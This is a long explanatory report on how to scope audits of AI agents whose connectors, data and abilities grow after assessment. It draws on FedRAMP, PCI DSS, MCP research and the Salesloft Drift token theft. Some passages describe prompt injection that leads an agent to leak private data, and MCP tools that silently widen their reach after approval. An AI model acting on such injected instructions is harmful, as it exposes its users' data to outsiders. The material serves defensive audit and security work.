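# Setting the scope of an audit when an AI system keeps gaining data, connections and abilities

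## What an audit covers and how use enlarges the system

An audit of a computer system is an independent examination that ends in a written conclusion about whether the system met certain requirements on a certain date or over a certain period. Customers, business partners and regulators rely on the conclusion because they cannot inspect the system themselves. This works well when the system changes little after the audit. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read data and take actions on someone's behalf, often change more. Staff connect the agent to more sources and add files to the sources it already reads, and the model's supplier replaces the model with a more capable one. The conclusion then describes a system with less data, fewer connections and fewer abilities than the one in use.

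### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call such an examination an assurance engagement. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2021 edition), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out its parts. A responsible party answers for the thing being examined. An assessor gathers evidence on whether that thing meets stated criteria and reports a conclusion in writing. The report is for users who want more than the responsible party's own word. The responsible party can be one of those users, but not the only one. *The five elements*, a guide from the English and Welsh accountancy institute ICAEW, notes that the users can still be in the same organisation as the responsible party. For example, a board can ask for assurance about work that its managers run.

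An audit's conclusion can depend on the criteria used. In an example from the IAASB, two people assess whether a company's customers are satisfied. One counts the complaints that the company resolved and the other counts repeat purchases within three months, so they can reach different conclusions about the same customers. Criteria therefore have to be definite enough for different assessors to apply them in much the same way. For example, an assessor can test "Only staff in a named role can open customer records", but "The agent handles data responsibly" is too vague to test.

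Evidence never removes all doubt. In a reasonable-assurance engagement, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion. In a limited-assurance engagement, the assessor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. In both, the assessor weighs the cost of gathering more evidence against its usefulness.

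METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) shows the parts of an audit in a real case. SOC 2 is an American form of report on how a service organisation protects the data it handles, and METR is a nonprofit that assesses catastrophic risks from AI. METR is the responsible party, the audit firm Insight Assurance is the assessor, and the criteria are the security criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The subject is the platform on which METR tests AI models. The scope excludes developers' sandboxes, non-production accounts and the services of Amazon, which hosts the platform. The report's users include METR's management, the platform's users, business partners and regulators. In the auditor's opinion, METR described the platform properly and designed its controls suitably "as of August 1, 2025".

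The auditor signed that opinion on 16 December 2025, four and a half months after the date it covers. In between, METR switched the main internal service it used and developed from Vivaria to Inspect Action. The report discloses the change in a short note, which is good practice, but the opinion still covers only 1 August.

### Attestation reports, certifications and authorizations

The result of an assessment can take several legal and practical forms, and accountants and standards bodies use the word "attestation" differently. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone other than the assessor, usually management, measures or describes the system, and the assessor gives an opinion on that account. If the assessor also does the measuring, accountants call the engagement direct. *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), the international vocabulary standard, uses "attestation"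 more broadly, for issuing any statement that something has met its requirements. Such a statement is a declaration if the company issues it about itself and a certification if an independent body issues it.

An attestation report in the accountants' sense, such as METR's, is a document containing an opinion, the description that the opinion is about, and the exclusions. Readers decide for themselves how much to rely on it. A certification is closer to a status, which the certifying body keeps valid by repeating assessment work at intervals, a process ISO/IEC calls surveillance. The body can suspend the certificate for all or part of its scope, or withdraw it. A pre-market authorization is a regulator's permission to sell a product, given before the product reaches the market, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for many medical devices. When the maker later alters the product, the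 question is whether the permission still covers it.

It also matters whether the assessor judged an AI system or the organisation that manages it. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Linford & Co, a firm that sells audits against the standard, says on its page *ISO 42001 AI Management System Certification Services* that a certificate covers how an organisation governs AI, with yearly surveillance over a three-year cycle, and does not endorse any particular AI system. Microsoft tells customers that Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat undergo regular independent audits for compliance with the standard. The two statements are compatible, because the product names can identify which part of Microsoft's governance the auditors examined. But a hurried buyer could mistake the certificate for an assessment of Copilot itself, including the mailboxes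 and folders it can open in the buyer's own company.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for assessing cloud services, used to call its result an authorization. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that far too many people, inside and outside government, misread this as meaning that the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using the service. The programme now calls the result a certification, partly to distinguish it from each agency's separate decision about operating its own systems.

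### Scope, data footprint and an invented agent

The scope of an assessment is the components, data, uses and time period that the assessor's conclusion covers. The data footprint of a system is all the data that it can read, change, send, keep or learn from at a given time, so a folder that the system has permission to open is part of the footprint even if the system has never opened it.

An invented example will make this concrete. A company runs a customer-support agent on a language model that it rents from an outside supplier. On assessment day the agent reads from three places:

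- a ticket system, which holds customers' messages and their attachments
- a customer database, with names, addresses and orders
- a help centre, whose articles anyone can read

Each link is a connector, a route by which an AI system reads from or acts on another system. The agent sends replies through the ticket system and cannot alter the customer database. It keeps no memory between conversations, and nobody trains a model on them. The assessor examines all of this, and on that day the audit's scope matches the agent's data footprint. The assessor concludes that the company's controls over customer data meet the criteria.

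The scope of an audit and the system's footprint stop matching as soon as the footprint grows, because the scope stays as the assessor set it. Unassessed growth is the part of the footprint that has appeared since the last assessment and that nobody independent has examined.

### Four ways a footprint grows

A system grows most visibly when someone adds a connector. If a sales team links its assistant to a shared drive so that the assistant can quote from old proposals, everything on the drive that the link's permissions let it reach immediately becomes part of the system's footprint, including files that aren't proposals.

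New data can also become available through an existing connector. Suppose a personnel assistant already has access to a folder of policy documents, and someone in payroll saves a salary spreadsheet there. The assistant can now read salaries, even though the connector and its permissions haven't changed.

The footprint also includes data that the system retains as memory or that its operators use for training. A scheduling assistant with a memory feature might note that an employee has hospital appointments on Tuesdays. The calendar entry was already in the footprint, but the note is a second copy, perhaps with a different retention period and different people able to see it. Deleting a record that was used for training does not remove whatever the model learned from it.

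The last is a new ability, which comes from a change to the model or a tool. An agent that handles only text may have access for a year to thousands of scanned passports attached to old messages, without being able to read them. When a new version of the model can read images, the passports enter the footprint although nobody has moved a file. Similarly, adding a "send" function to a tool that could only read increases what the agent can pass on.

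An assessor who returns later will look first at change tickets, the records an organisation creates when someone requests, tests and approves a change. Whether the system's growth appears in these tickets depends largely on who caused it.

| Growth | When there is normally a ticket | When there is normally none |
|---|---|---|
| New connector | Engineers add it through the change procedure | An employee attaches it in a tool that needs no engineer |
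| New data behind an old connector | A team plans a bulk import or migration | People save files and send messages as usual |
| Data kept or used for training | A team switches on memory or starts a training run | The agent stores each further item |
| New ability | The company itself moves to a new model or tool | A supplier updates a hosted model or tool behind the same name |

New data behind an old connector is the hardest of these to catch, because saving files is ordinary use and no reasonable procedure would require approval for each one. The controls in METR's report reflect how organisations usually think about change. The criterion the auditor applied mentions changes to "infrastructure, data, software, and procedures", while the control METR lists for authorizing, testing and approving changes before release mentions only software and infrastructure. An organisation's change tickets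 can therefore be complete even though the system has grown a good deal.

*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes conditions in which it becomes common for systems to grow without anyone filing a change ticket. Staff with no engineering training now build agents in low-code and conversational tools. Such an agent looks like a spreadsheet to its maker, but it depends on models, data sources, permissions and outside services that change without the maker touching anything. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, nobody could answer when someone asked how anyone would detect that one of these agents had stopped working properly, and who would get the alert.

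Levy and Berger worry about agents that fail, though their evidence for how common the problem is comes from industry observation rather than a count. Still, the same lack of records would also hide an agent's growth, which is probably harder to notice than failure. When an agent loses a source, its answers get worse and a user eventually complains. Gaining a source may well improve its answers, which would give users no reason to complain.

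### What the conclusion covers six months later

Six months after the support agent was assessed, a prospective customer's security team reads the assessor's conclusion and has to decide what it covers.

Under the accountants' rules, a conclusion about a process ordinarily extends only to the end of the period examined. IAASB explicitly says that the assessor offers no conclusion about whether the process will keep working. METR's auditor adds the standard warning that controls may become inadequate "because of changes in conditions". So the conclusion covers the agent with its three sources, on that day. This correctly describes what the evidence supports, but a strictly historical statement doesn't settle whether the security team should hand over data now.

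Salesforce's *SOC 3 Report* (2026), on a platform that includes its AI agent product Agentforce, covers 1 September 2025 to 31 January 2026, and Salesforce last updated the report's entry on 13 March. Anyone who opened it at the end of July was reading about the platform as it had been six months before. To apply the report to the current platform, they had to assume that its conclusion still held, and how reasonable that is depends on how fast the system changes. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, though they give no measured rate. They recommend attaching explicit assumptions to each finding and letting the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

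Other papers would go further. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats every intervention as a new claim about how the system behaves and requires separate evidence for each one. This applies even to improvements, such as restricting an agent's permissions, and to refreshing its data. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates for agents that a developer would have to renew, by repeating the whole issuing procedure, when the agent's technical specifications or operating environment change. That rule would be hard to follow literally. If new customer messages count as a change of environment, the support agent would need a new certificate on its first morning. Excluding those messages would require someone to define which changes do count.

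Drawing the scope too narrowly produces false reassurance. A precise, well-supported conclusion about three named sources on one date can still mislead once the agent reads a fourth, because customers hear only that the system was "audited". Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for conclusions that treat part of a system as if it were enough to judge the whole. A company also has some incentive to lead readers into this error, since it would most like to leave out the source that would be hardest to defend.

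Drawing the scope too widely causes problems that are easier to overlook. Suppose the company asks for a conclusion about all the data the agent may ever reach. An assessor cannot examine a source that does not exist yet, and the IAASB does not allow a clean conclusion when the necessary evidence is unavailable. The assessor can only conclude something more general, perhaps that the company has a sensible process for approving new sources. That may be true and worth knowing, but it provides very little information about any one source. If each addition instead has to wait for a new assessment, the company faces extra fees and delays, and staff have a reason to add sources without telling anyone. Levy and Berger note that more frequent checks catch problems sooner but add cost and operational noise, and they would keep the strict checks for agents whose failure would do real damage.

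The accountants' framework offers a partial solution. Where suitable criteria exist for only some aspects of a subject, the assessor can examine just those, and the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. For the support agent, the report would name the ticket system, the customer database and the help centre, and state that its conclusion does not extend to sources added later. A security team reading it six months later would at least know to ask the company first whether it had added any.

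## Listing what the system can reach

An audit report can name an agent's data sources only if someone has listed them. This inventory should record what the agent can reach on a given date, which is often more than its designers meant it to use. The company that runs the agent normally draws up the inventory, and the assessor checks it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tell auditors to verify that a company has defined and documented its agents' roles, their authorized actions and the APIs they can use (interfaces through which one program calls another). Such a document records what the company intends, so the assessor still has to compare it with the agent's actual access.

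### Drawing up the inventory

It makes sense to start with identities, because access depends on them. An identity is an account under which the agent acts, and a credential is the password, key or token that proves the agent may use the account. Some agents have their own account, while others borrow the account of whoever is asking. Many companies already run access reviews, in which managers confirm who should still have access to what, but these are a poor substitute for an inventory. EY's *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting* lists omitting non-human accounts and groups nested inside other groups as common failings of these reviews. EY also examined more than 2,000 assurance reports and found that 40% of the deviations (controls that did not work as described) in SOC 2 reports concerned access to systems.

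The next step is to work out each identity's effective permissions, meaning everything its roles, groups, shared folders and inherited grants together allow it to do. The surest method is to sign in as the agent and test what it can do. The designers of the support agent may have wanted it to read names, addresses and orders, but its account might be able to open every table in the customer database. Approvals can also allow more than the user intended. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) points out that a user who approves a file-reading tool so that an agent can read source code usually also lets it read stored passwords later, because the approval applies to the tool, not the file.

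An inventory has to list permissions that the agent no longer needs, as well as those it uses, because leftover permissions can still work. *CreepScope* (2026) defines privilege creep as a capability that remains reachable after the last step of the work that justified it. In a small simulated mail workflow, the researchers injected a "send" action after the agent no longer had a reason to send. The action went through in all nine runs where permissions persisted, and in none of the three where they expired with each step.

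The next items on the list are the connectors and the tools each one offers. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Under MCP, a program called a server offers tools, such as "search tickets" or "send email". An AI application connects to the server and lets its model choose which tools to use. It is hard to tell from a connector's name which tools it offers. In *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) extracted 1,328,233 tools from 110,482 server projects, or about 12 per project. They had to read the source code because the marketplaces that list servers rarely list their tools.

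Even finding the connectors means checking several file names and locations. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) studied 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. Most keep their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, mcp.json. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) add that some of these files are in a user's profile and others are in individual projects, so searching only one place misses the files in the other. They also note that a server on an employee's own computer runs with that employee's permissions. It can therefore reach whatever the employee can open, even if the names of its tools suggest less access.

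The rest of the inventory covers where data goes. It should include every store the agent writes to, any memory it keeps, and any data used to train or adjust the model. If the agent can call other agents, the inventory should also include what they can reach. A support agent that can request an invoice from a billing agent can reach invoices, even though it has no connector to the billing system.

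For the support agent on assessment day, the inventory is short:

| What to list | Entry for the support agent | What people tend to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identities and credentials | One account of its own, with a key for each system | Old keys from testing |
| Effective permissions | Read tickets, customer records and articles; write replies | Tables and folders nobody meant it to open |
| Connectors and tools | Three connectors, with a reading tool on each and a reply tool on one | Tools the agent has never called |
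| Stores it writes to | The ticket system | Logs, and copies at the model's supplier |
| Memory and training data | None | Conversations saved for later testing |
| Other agents | None | Automations that start when a ticket closes |

Each entry needs a date and a note of how someone checked it, since an entry copied from a design document is weaker evidence than one from a live test. Once the inventory is made, someone still has to decide which items belong in the audit's scope.

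### Tool lists that change after approval

An application that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) learns what tools a server offers by requesting a list. The server returns each tool's name, a schema specifying the inputs the tool accepts, and usually a description. The list can change between requests. In an example from the MCP project's Python toolkit, an application receives a notice that the tools have changed, requests the list again and finds a new tool called "sprint_report".

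The standard's July 2026 revision makes these changes somewhat easier to follow. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, servers must now attach a freshness hint to each list, showing how long the application can rely on its copy. Applications receive notices of changes only if they request them. These notices go to the application and may not reach a person. Majeed and colleagues also point out that MCP does not require anyone to approve a tool before it runs. They found that only 37.2% of applications had a step that blocks a tool until the user agrees. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 applications and developer toolkits in their default setup and found that 32 had no approval step for an ordinary tool call.

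Existing tools can also gain reach without changing their names. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a server built to alter a file-reading tool in the middle of a session. The tool keeps its name and description, but it is no longer confined to a restricted area and now accepts a web address as input. Microsoft's code editor VS Code identifies tools by name, so a user's earlier approval carries over to the altered tool. A security scanner tested in the paper gave no warning because it checks only the description.

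Asking the user again after every change would solve this but produce many requests. Across the updates that *SchemaCaps* examined, that rule would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools, 807 of them for changes to a title or description alone. People who see that many requests will probably start approving them without reading. Asking only when the inputs change cuts the number to 1,197, plus 907 approvals for entirely new tools.

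Comparing lists of tools can also miss changes because a tool's behaviour can change while its listing stays the same. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two versions of GitHub's MCP server that respond differently to a request to create a code repository when the request gives only a name. The older version creates a public repository, and the newer one creates a private repository. GitHub changed the tool's listing in that case, but the paper also reports another server whose relevant listing was identical across two releases. An inventory should therefore record each server's version as well as its tools.

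Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, took a snapshot of the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one. Just over half had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6% of cases at least one change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same, and 370 servers had moved to a different host under the same name. Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day.

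These figures probably overstate the problem for a careful company, because many silent changes are just edits to a description, and few people seem to use the median server in the registry, which has a single star on GitHub. They also understate it by leaving out changes to the tools themselves, which Kraishan could not count because the registry does not record tool definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) did track tools, and found that by the latest versions developers had modified 32.5% of the original ones and deprecated another 22.1%. The average number of tools per server also rose. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), which followed a registry for 89 days, found that rechecking only the servers that have changed before misses too many of the later changes.

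### Permissions borrowed from a user

An agent that acts under a user's account can reach whatever the user can reach. Suppose a manager uses an assistant that searches company files through the manager's account. When the manager joins a hiring panel, someone adds them to a group that can open applicants' files, and the assistant can then open those files too. Nobody has changed the assistant itself, so the only record of its new access is the change to the manager's group membership.

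Access tends to accumulate. EY's auditors commonly see employees move to new roles while keeping the access from their old ones, and an assistant that uses their accounts keeps it too. Giving assistants access through people's accounts seems to be common. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covers a survey in which most respondents said that their agents inherit access originally intended for a human.

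When an agent borrows the requesting user's account, what it can reach also depends on who that user is. With 400 users, it could have up to 400 different sets of permissions, more than the inventory can reasonably list. A workable entry would state the rule ("whatever the requesting user can open") and record what a few accounts, including the one with the widest access, could open on a given date. The assessor can then examine how the company controls its users' permissions, since these determine what the agent can reach.

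### Why counting systems understates growth

Each new system gives the agent another place to read and lets it carry data between that system and the old ones. If an agent connects to n systems, data from each could flow to any of the other n − 1, so there are at most n(n − 1) directed flows. Adding one system to n existing ones adds 2n possible flows, so a sixth system raises the maximum from 20 to 30.

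Suppose an assessor examined three systems and the agent later connects to six in total. The assessor has covered half of the systems, but only 6 of the 30 possible flows between them, or 20%.

The formula gives an upper bound because data can flow into a system only if the agent can write to it. On assessment day, the support agent can read three systems but write only to the ticket system, so only two of the six possible flows exist, from the customer database and the help centre into the ticket system. Suppose the company then adds three systems that the agent can read, two of which it can also write to. The agent can now write to three systems, and each can receive data from the other five. That makes 15 actual flows, half of the upper bound. The assessor examined two of them, so the share examined has fallen to 13%.

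The count leaves out movement within a single system, such as text from one customer's ticket appearing in a reply to another customer. It also gives every flow the same weight, even though copying a public help article into a ticket harms nobody.

### Combinations that raise the risk

Reading private data, reading content written by outsiders, and sending information out are much riskier together than separately. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An outsider can therefore hide an instruction in a web page or email, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent can also read private data and send information out, the instruction can make it send that data to the outsider.

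Removing any one of the three stops this attack. Without private data the agent has nothing worth stealing, and without an outward channel it cannot send out what it finds. If it never reads outsiders' text, the attacker has no way to reach it, although it can still make mistakes. Stein (2026) similarly says in *How are AI agents used?* that an agent is more likely to meet manipulative instructions when it browses the open web, and that it can act on them only if it has the tools to do so.

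The support agent already has all three abilities on assessment day, because it reads tickets from strangers, can access the private customer database, and sends replies to the strangers. A competent assessor would test that combination. If the company later connects a folder of contracts, an agent that reads outsiders' text and replies to them can also read the contracts. The person approving the connection may miss this, because a read-only link to an internal folder looks harmless on its own. Someone reviewing a new connector should therefore look at what the agent can already do, as well as at the connector.

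### How many connections agents have, and who knows

Published measurements mostly count available connectors, which is easier than counting those in use. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found 8,401 valid projects across six marketplaces, over half of them low-value or abandoned. About a year later, Tang and colleagues found 124,267 distinct projects across 17 marketplaces. The supply has clearly grown a lot, but the two counts don't give a growth rate because the teams searched different places and applied different checks. Growth may have slowed. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) traced 33,319 MCP repositories on GitHub and found that growth peaked in March 2026.

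Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, comes closer to measuring use. Using download figures for 3,854 servers, Stein estimates that tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. The shift still matters for an audit's scope, because an agent can move data from the other systems it reaches into any system it can write to.

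Most of the evidence on deployed agents comes from companies that sell security products. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* reports that just over half of nearly 10,000 developer environments had live MCP connections. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) describes a separate dataset of 3,044 Snyk customer accounts, 33% of which showed signs of an agent framework or an MCP server. The share was 28.4% in the study's first edition, but that edition covered only about 500 environments, so some of the rise could come from the change in the sample. Both datasets come from Snyk and describe software developers, who probably adopt these tools earlier than most staff.

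The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the past year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents. A company that sells agent-discovery software paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The press release's headline, that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents", goes further than the answers, since a discovered agent is no longer unknown, but the gap between respondents' confidence and their experience is harder to dismiss.

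In another survey from the same month, nearly three-quarters of 228 respondents said that agents often get more access than they need (Security Point Break, 2026). The survey collected opinions and did not measure permissions. None of these studies reports how many connectors a typical deployed agent holds or how quickly that number rises, which would help most in setting a scope.

### The theft of access tokens from Salesloft Drift

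In August 2025 an attacker showed how far a single integration can reach. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many Drift customers had connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept records of their own customers. Such connections usually rely on OAuth tokens, strings that let one program use another service on an account holder's behalf without a password. Anyone who holds a token can generally do whatever the program could do.

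Larsen, Lin and colleagues investigated the theft for Google and its security firm Mandiant, and described it in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025). From 8 August to at least 18 August, the attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Google told The Hacker News that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI*, 2025).

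When Google published its report on 26 August, Salesloft indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Larsen and colleagues withdrew that reassurance because the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

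A scope statement that covered only Salesforce's own platform would have given these customers no warning and could still have been accurate, because the investigators found that the theft did not come from a weakness in the core platform. A customer's own audit might have listed Salesforce and left out the programs connected to it. A data-handling test would have put Drift in scope whether or not anyone had listed it, because that test includes whatever is likely to handle the protected data.

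The most useful statement would have named Drift, each service it connected to, and the records that each token could open. It would not have prevented the theft, but it would have let customers see at once what the attacker could read and given them less reason to rely on the early assurance about Salesforce. It would still have missed part of the exposure unless someone had also checked the records for passwords and keys, since a cloud key in a support case can open a system that Drift was never connected to. The investigators' first recommendation was to review every third-party integration associated with Drift, so companies without an inventory had to draw one up after the theft.

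## Choosing the rule that decides what is in scope

Once an inventory shows what an agent can reach, the company and its assessor need a rule for deciding which of those items the assessment covers. The rule should still give a sensible answer after the agent has grown. There are five main candidates:

- **A fixed list:** a component is in scope if the scope document names it.
- **The data-handling test:** a component is in scope if it is likely to handle the protected data or affect its security.
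- **Connectivity:** a component is in scope if it can reach the zone that holds the protected data.
- **Intended purpose:** a component is in scope if the system needs it for its stated job.
- **The change process:** the assessor examines how the company admits new components, in place of the components themselves.

One case shows how the rules differ. Four months after the assessment, the company that runs the support agent connects the agent to a shared drive so that it can quote product manuals. The agent's account can read every folder on the drive. One folder contains a spreadsheet of refund requests, with customers' names and bank details, which someone in accounts saved there a year ago. The people who connect the drive don't know about the spreadsheet.

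### A fixed list of components

The drive is out of scope under a fixed list because nobody listed it. The assessor's conclusion is still accurate, but customers learn nothing from it about the spreadsheet.

Lists have advantages, because two assessors with the same list will examine the same things, the company can predict the fee, and a reader can look up whether a component is included. US federal agencies define their systems this way, by drawing an "authorization boundary". FedRAMP's *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* (2025) quotes the official definition from a government circular, which includes "all components of an information system to be authorized for operation" and excludes connected systems that have their own authorization. The circular also gives agencies "significant flexibility" in deciding what counts as a system, so what is in scope depends a good deal on who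 draws up the list.

A list compiled from what a company knows will also miss data the company has forgotten. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) writes the security rules for payment card data. In its 2016 interview *Council CTO Discusses Scoping and Segmentation Guidance*, its technology chief, Troy Leach, said breach investigations kept finding companies that hadn't known the compromised systems held card data. Lists also go out of date quickly when components are short-lived. A working group described in PCI SSC's *Coffee with the Council Podcast* made maintaining inventories of short-lived cloud services one of its five topics.

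A company can set the scope with a dated list of components if it keeps the list current and states that later additions are excluded. This works well for a system that gains a source once or twice a year. For an agent that gains one every week, the exclusions soon matter more than the listed components. A dated list is still the clearest record of what an assessor examined, even where another rule decides what is in scope.

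### FedRAMP's data-handling test

FedRAMP no longer uses the authorization boundary for its own certifications. In its 2025 draft, it argued that boundaries suited older systems, which often had a physical or logical edge that contained the flow of information. It also found the term confusing, because an agency's boundary always includes more than the cloud service it has bought. FedRAMP proposed replacing the boundary with "a simple and reasonable test".

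The final version, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), requires a cloud provider to include every information resource that is "likely to handle" federal customer data or "likely to impact" whether that data stays confidential, accurate and available. Together, these resources make up the service that FedRAMP certifies.

Much depends on the definitions, which FedRAMP (2026) publishes separately:

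- An *information resource* can be a person, a policy or a piece of equipment, as well as software or information.
- To *handle* information is to do anything with it, including storing it or merely accessing it.
- *Federal customer data* is whatever an agency or its authorized users supply to the service for processing or storage. It excludes account information and the usage data that the provider generates.
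- *Likely* means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context".

Suppose the company offers its agent as a cloud service and a federal agency supplied some of the refund requests. The shared drive then stores federal customer data, so under the test it is in scope as soon as it becomes part of the service, even though nobody has noticed the spreadsheet.

A drive that held only manuals could also be in scope under the second half of the test, because it could affect the security of customer data without storing any. If outsiders can edit the manuals, they can use prompt injection to make the agent leak records from the customer database.

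FedRAMP also requires the provider to identify, document and explain the information flows and security categories of all resources in the service. A security category is a rating of how much harm a loss of security would cause, and it can differ between resources. For the support agent, the provider would have to show that text can pass from the drive into replies to customers, which a plain list of components would not reveal.

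A third-party resource is any resource not entirely within the assessment scope. The rented language model and a drive hosted by a storage company would probably both qualify. For each third-party resource that meets the main test, the provider must document how it uses and configures the resource, why it needs it, and which mitigations and compensating controls reduce the potential effect on federal data. Unlike this rule, the 2025 draft treated suppliers differently depending on whether they had their own FedRAMP approval. It covered only the provider's configuration and use of the service if the supplier had approval, and every aspect of the service that met the test if it did not.

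Metadata, such as logs and usage records, is in scope only if it meets the main test. A log of response times would probably be out of scope. A log that accidentally recorded access keys would be in scope, because anyone who read it could use the keys to open the data. In *FedRAMP 20x* (2025), the law firm Sheppard Mullin expected the draft's treatment of metadata to be much discussed in the public comments.

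Software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's own systems is out of scope if the provider does not operate it under shared responsibility with the agency. FedRAMP's examples include mobile apps and "agents", in the older sense of small helper programs. A connector that agency staff install on their own laptops could be excluded, even if it can open every file they can. The 2025 draft stated that cloud resources that control or communicate with such software remain in scope if they meet the test, and the final rule's wording seems to lead to the same result. The agency still has to examine the installed part itself.

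FedRAMP is phasing the rule in. Its two types of certification are Rev5, which relies mainly on documented plans, and 20x, which relies mainly on measured outcomes. The rule has been mandatory for new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026 and becomes mandatory for new Rev5 certifications on 1 January 2027. Services that already hold either type must also comply from 1 January 2027, but they have a grace period until their first independent assessment that starts after that date. In December 2026, some certified services may therefore still use a scope based on the old boundary.

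### In scope but not yet examined

A resource comes into FedRAMP's scope as soon as it meets the test, even if that happens after the assessment. The evidence behind the certificate can cover only what existed at the time of the assessment, so the shared drive can belong to the certified service before anyone independent has looked at it. FedRAMP's independent assessments typically take place once a year, so the drive could go months without independent review unless FedRAMP's rules on changes require an earlier one.

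When the drive is in scope, the provider has to document the drive's information flows, protect it to FedRAMP's standard and include it in the next assessment. But a customer can't tell from these duties whether the drive is secure today.

A careful buyer could easily read that the scope includes everything likely to handle federal data, learn that the drive handles such data, and wrongly conclude that an assessor has checked the drive. A fixed list would at least have shown that the drive was missing. The simplest remedy is to publish the rule with a dated list of the resources the assessor examined. For the support agent, the list would name three sources while the rule now covers four, so the buyer could see that one source has not been assessed.

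### What "likely" means when an agent chooses its own sources

An engineer can usually find out which sources an ordinary program will open by reading its code. An agent may decide which sources to open while it is working, so its designers can only estimate the probability that it will open a given folder. That estimate depends heavily on the period they consider.

Suppose the agent opens a particular folder in one conversation out of every 1,000. If the conversations are independent, the probability that it opens the folder at least once in n conversations is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% after 100 conversations, 50% after 693 and 99% after 5,000. Whether the agent is likely to open the folder therefore depends on the period considered. FedRAMP's definition of "likely" doesn't specify a period, so the provider and assessor should agree on one. The time until the next assessment is a natural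 choice.

Judging folders one at a time can also hide how likely the agent is to open at least one of them. Suppose an agent can open 50 folders and has a 2% chance of opening each during the year. Each folder is unlikely to be opened, but the chance that the agent opens at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, if the openings are independent. A provider that excluded all 50, each for a plausible reason, would probably have excluded a folder that the agent opens.

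Past behaviour is also a poor guide when an attacker may be involved. Someone who hides an instruction in a support ticket can direct the agent to a folder it has never opened.

The safer reading is to treat the agent as likely to use anything its accounts can open, unless a control outside the model prevents it. An instruction in the agent's prompt to avoid a folder would not be enough. FedRAMP's wording permits this reading but doesn't require it. The reading fits well with new PCI SSC guidance on AI. *PCI SSC calls for human approval of AI agent actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends enforcing access restrictions through independent controls such as identity management and network isolation.

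One objection is that this reading brings far too much into scope, since an agent with access to a whole company drive would need an assessment of the whole drive. The company can usually avoid that by giving the agent's account access only to the manuals folder, which also makes the agent safer. The approach is harder to apply to an agent that browses the open web, since nobody can assess every page. For such an agent, the assessor can treat all pages as untrusted input and test what the agent sends out. For example, if the agent looks up a customer's address in a search engine, the search engine has handled protected data.

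### Connectivity and the rule for payment cards

The connectivity rule puts the shared drive in scope, whatever it contains, because the agent links it to the customer database. The rule's main advantage over the data-handling test is that nobody has to find the spreadsheet first. The data-handling test works only as well as the company knows where its data is.

The best-known example is PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, which applies to organisations that handle payment card data. PCI SSC began work on the next version in June 2026 by asking for feedback on the current one, 4.0.1. Its *Request for Comments* encouraged suggestions on how the standard could support innovation in AI.

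PCI DSS combines data handling with connectivity. It applies to:

- components, people and processes that store, process or transmit card data
- components that do none of this but have "unrestricted connectivity" to components that do
- components, people and processes that "could impact the security" of card data

The first two groups form the cardholder data environment. Other systems that connect to it are often called "connected-to" systems. *Appropriate PCI Management Scoping Under Version 4.0.1*, from the accounting and consulting firm Crowe, puts them in scope whether they connect directly or indirectly, along with systems that provide the environment with security services or affect its configuration. "Could impact" is also broader than FedRAMP's "likely to impact", because under it a company can't exclude a component on the ground that an impact is improbable.

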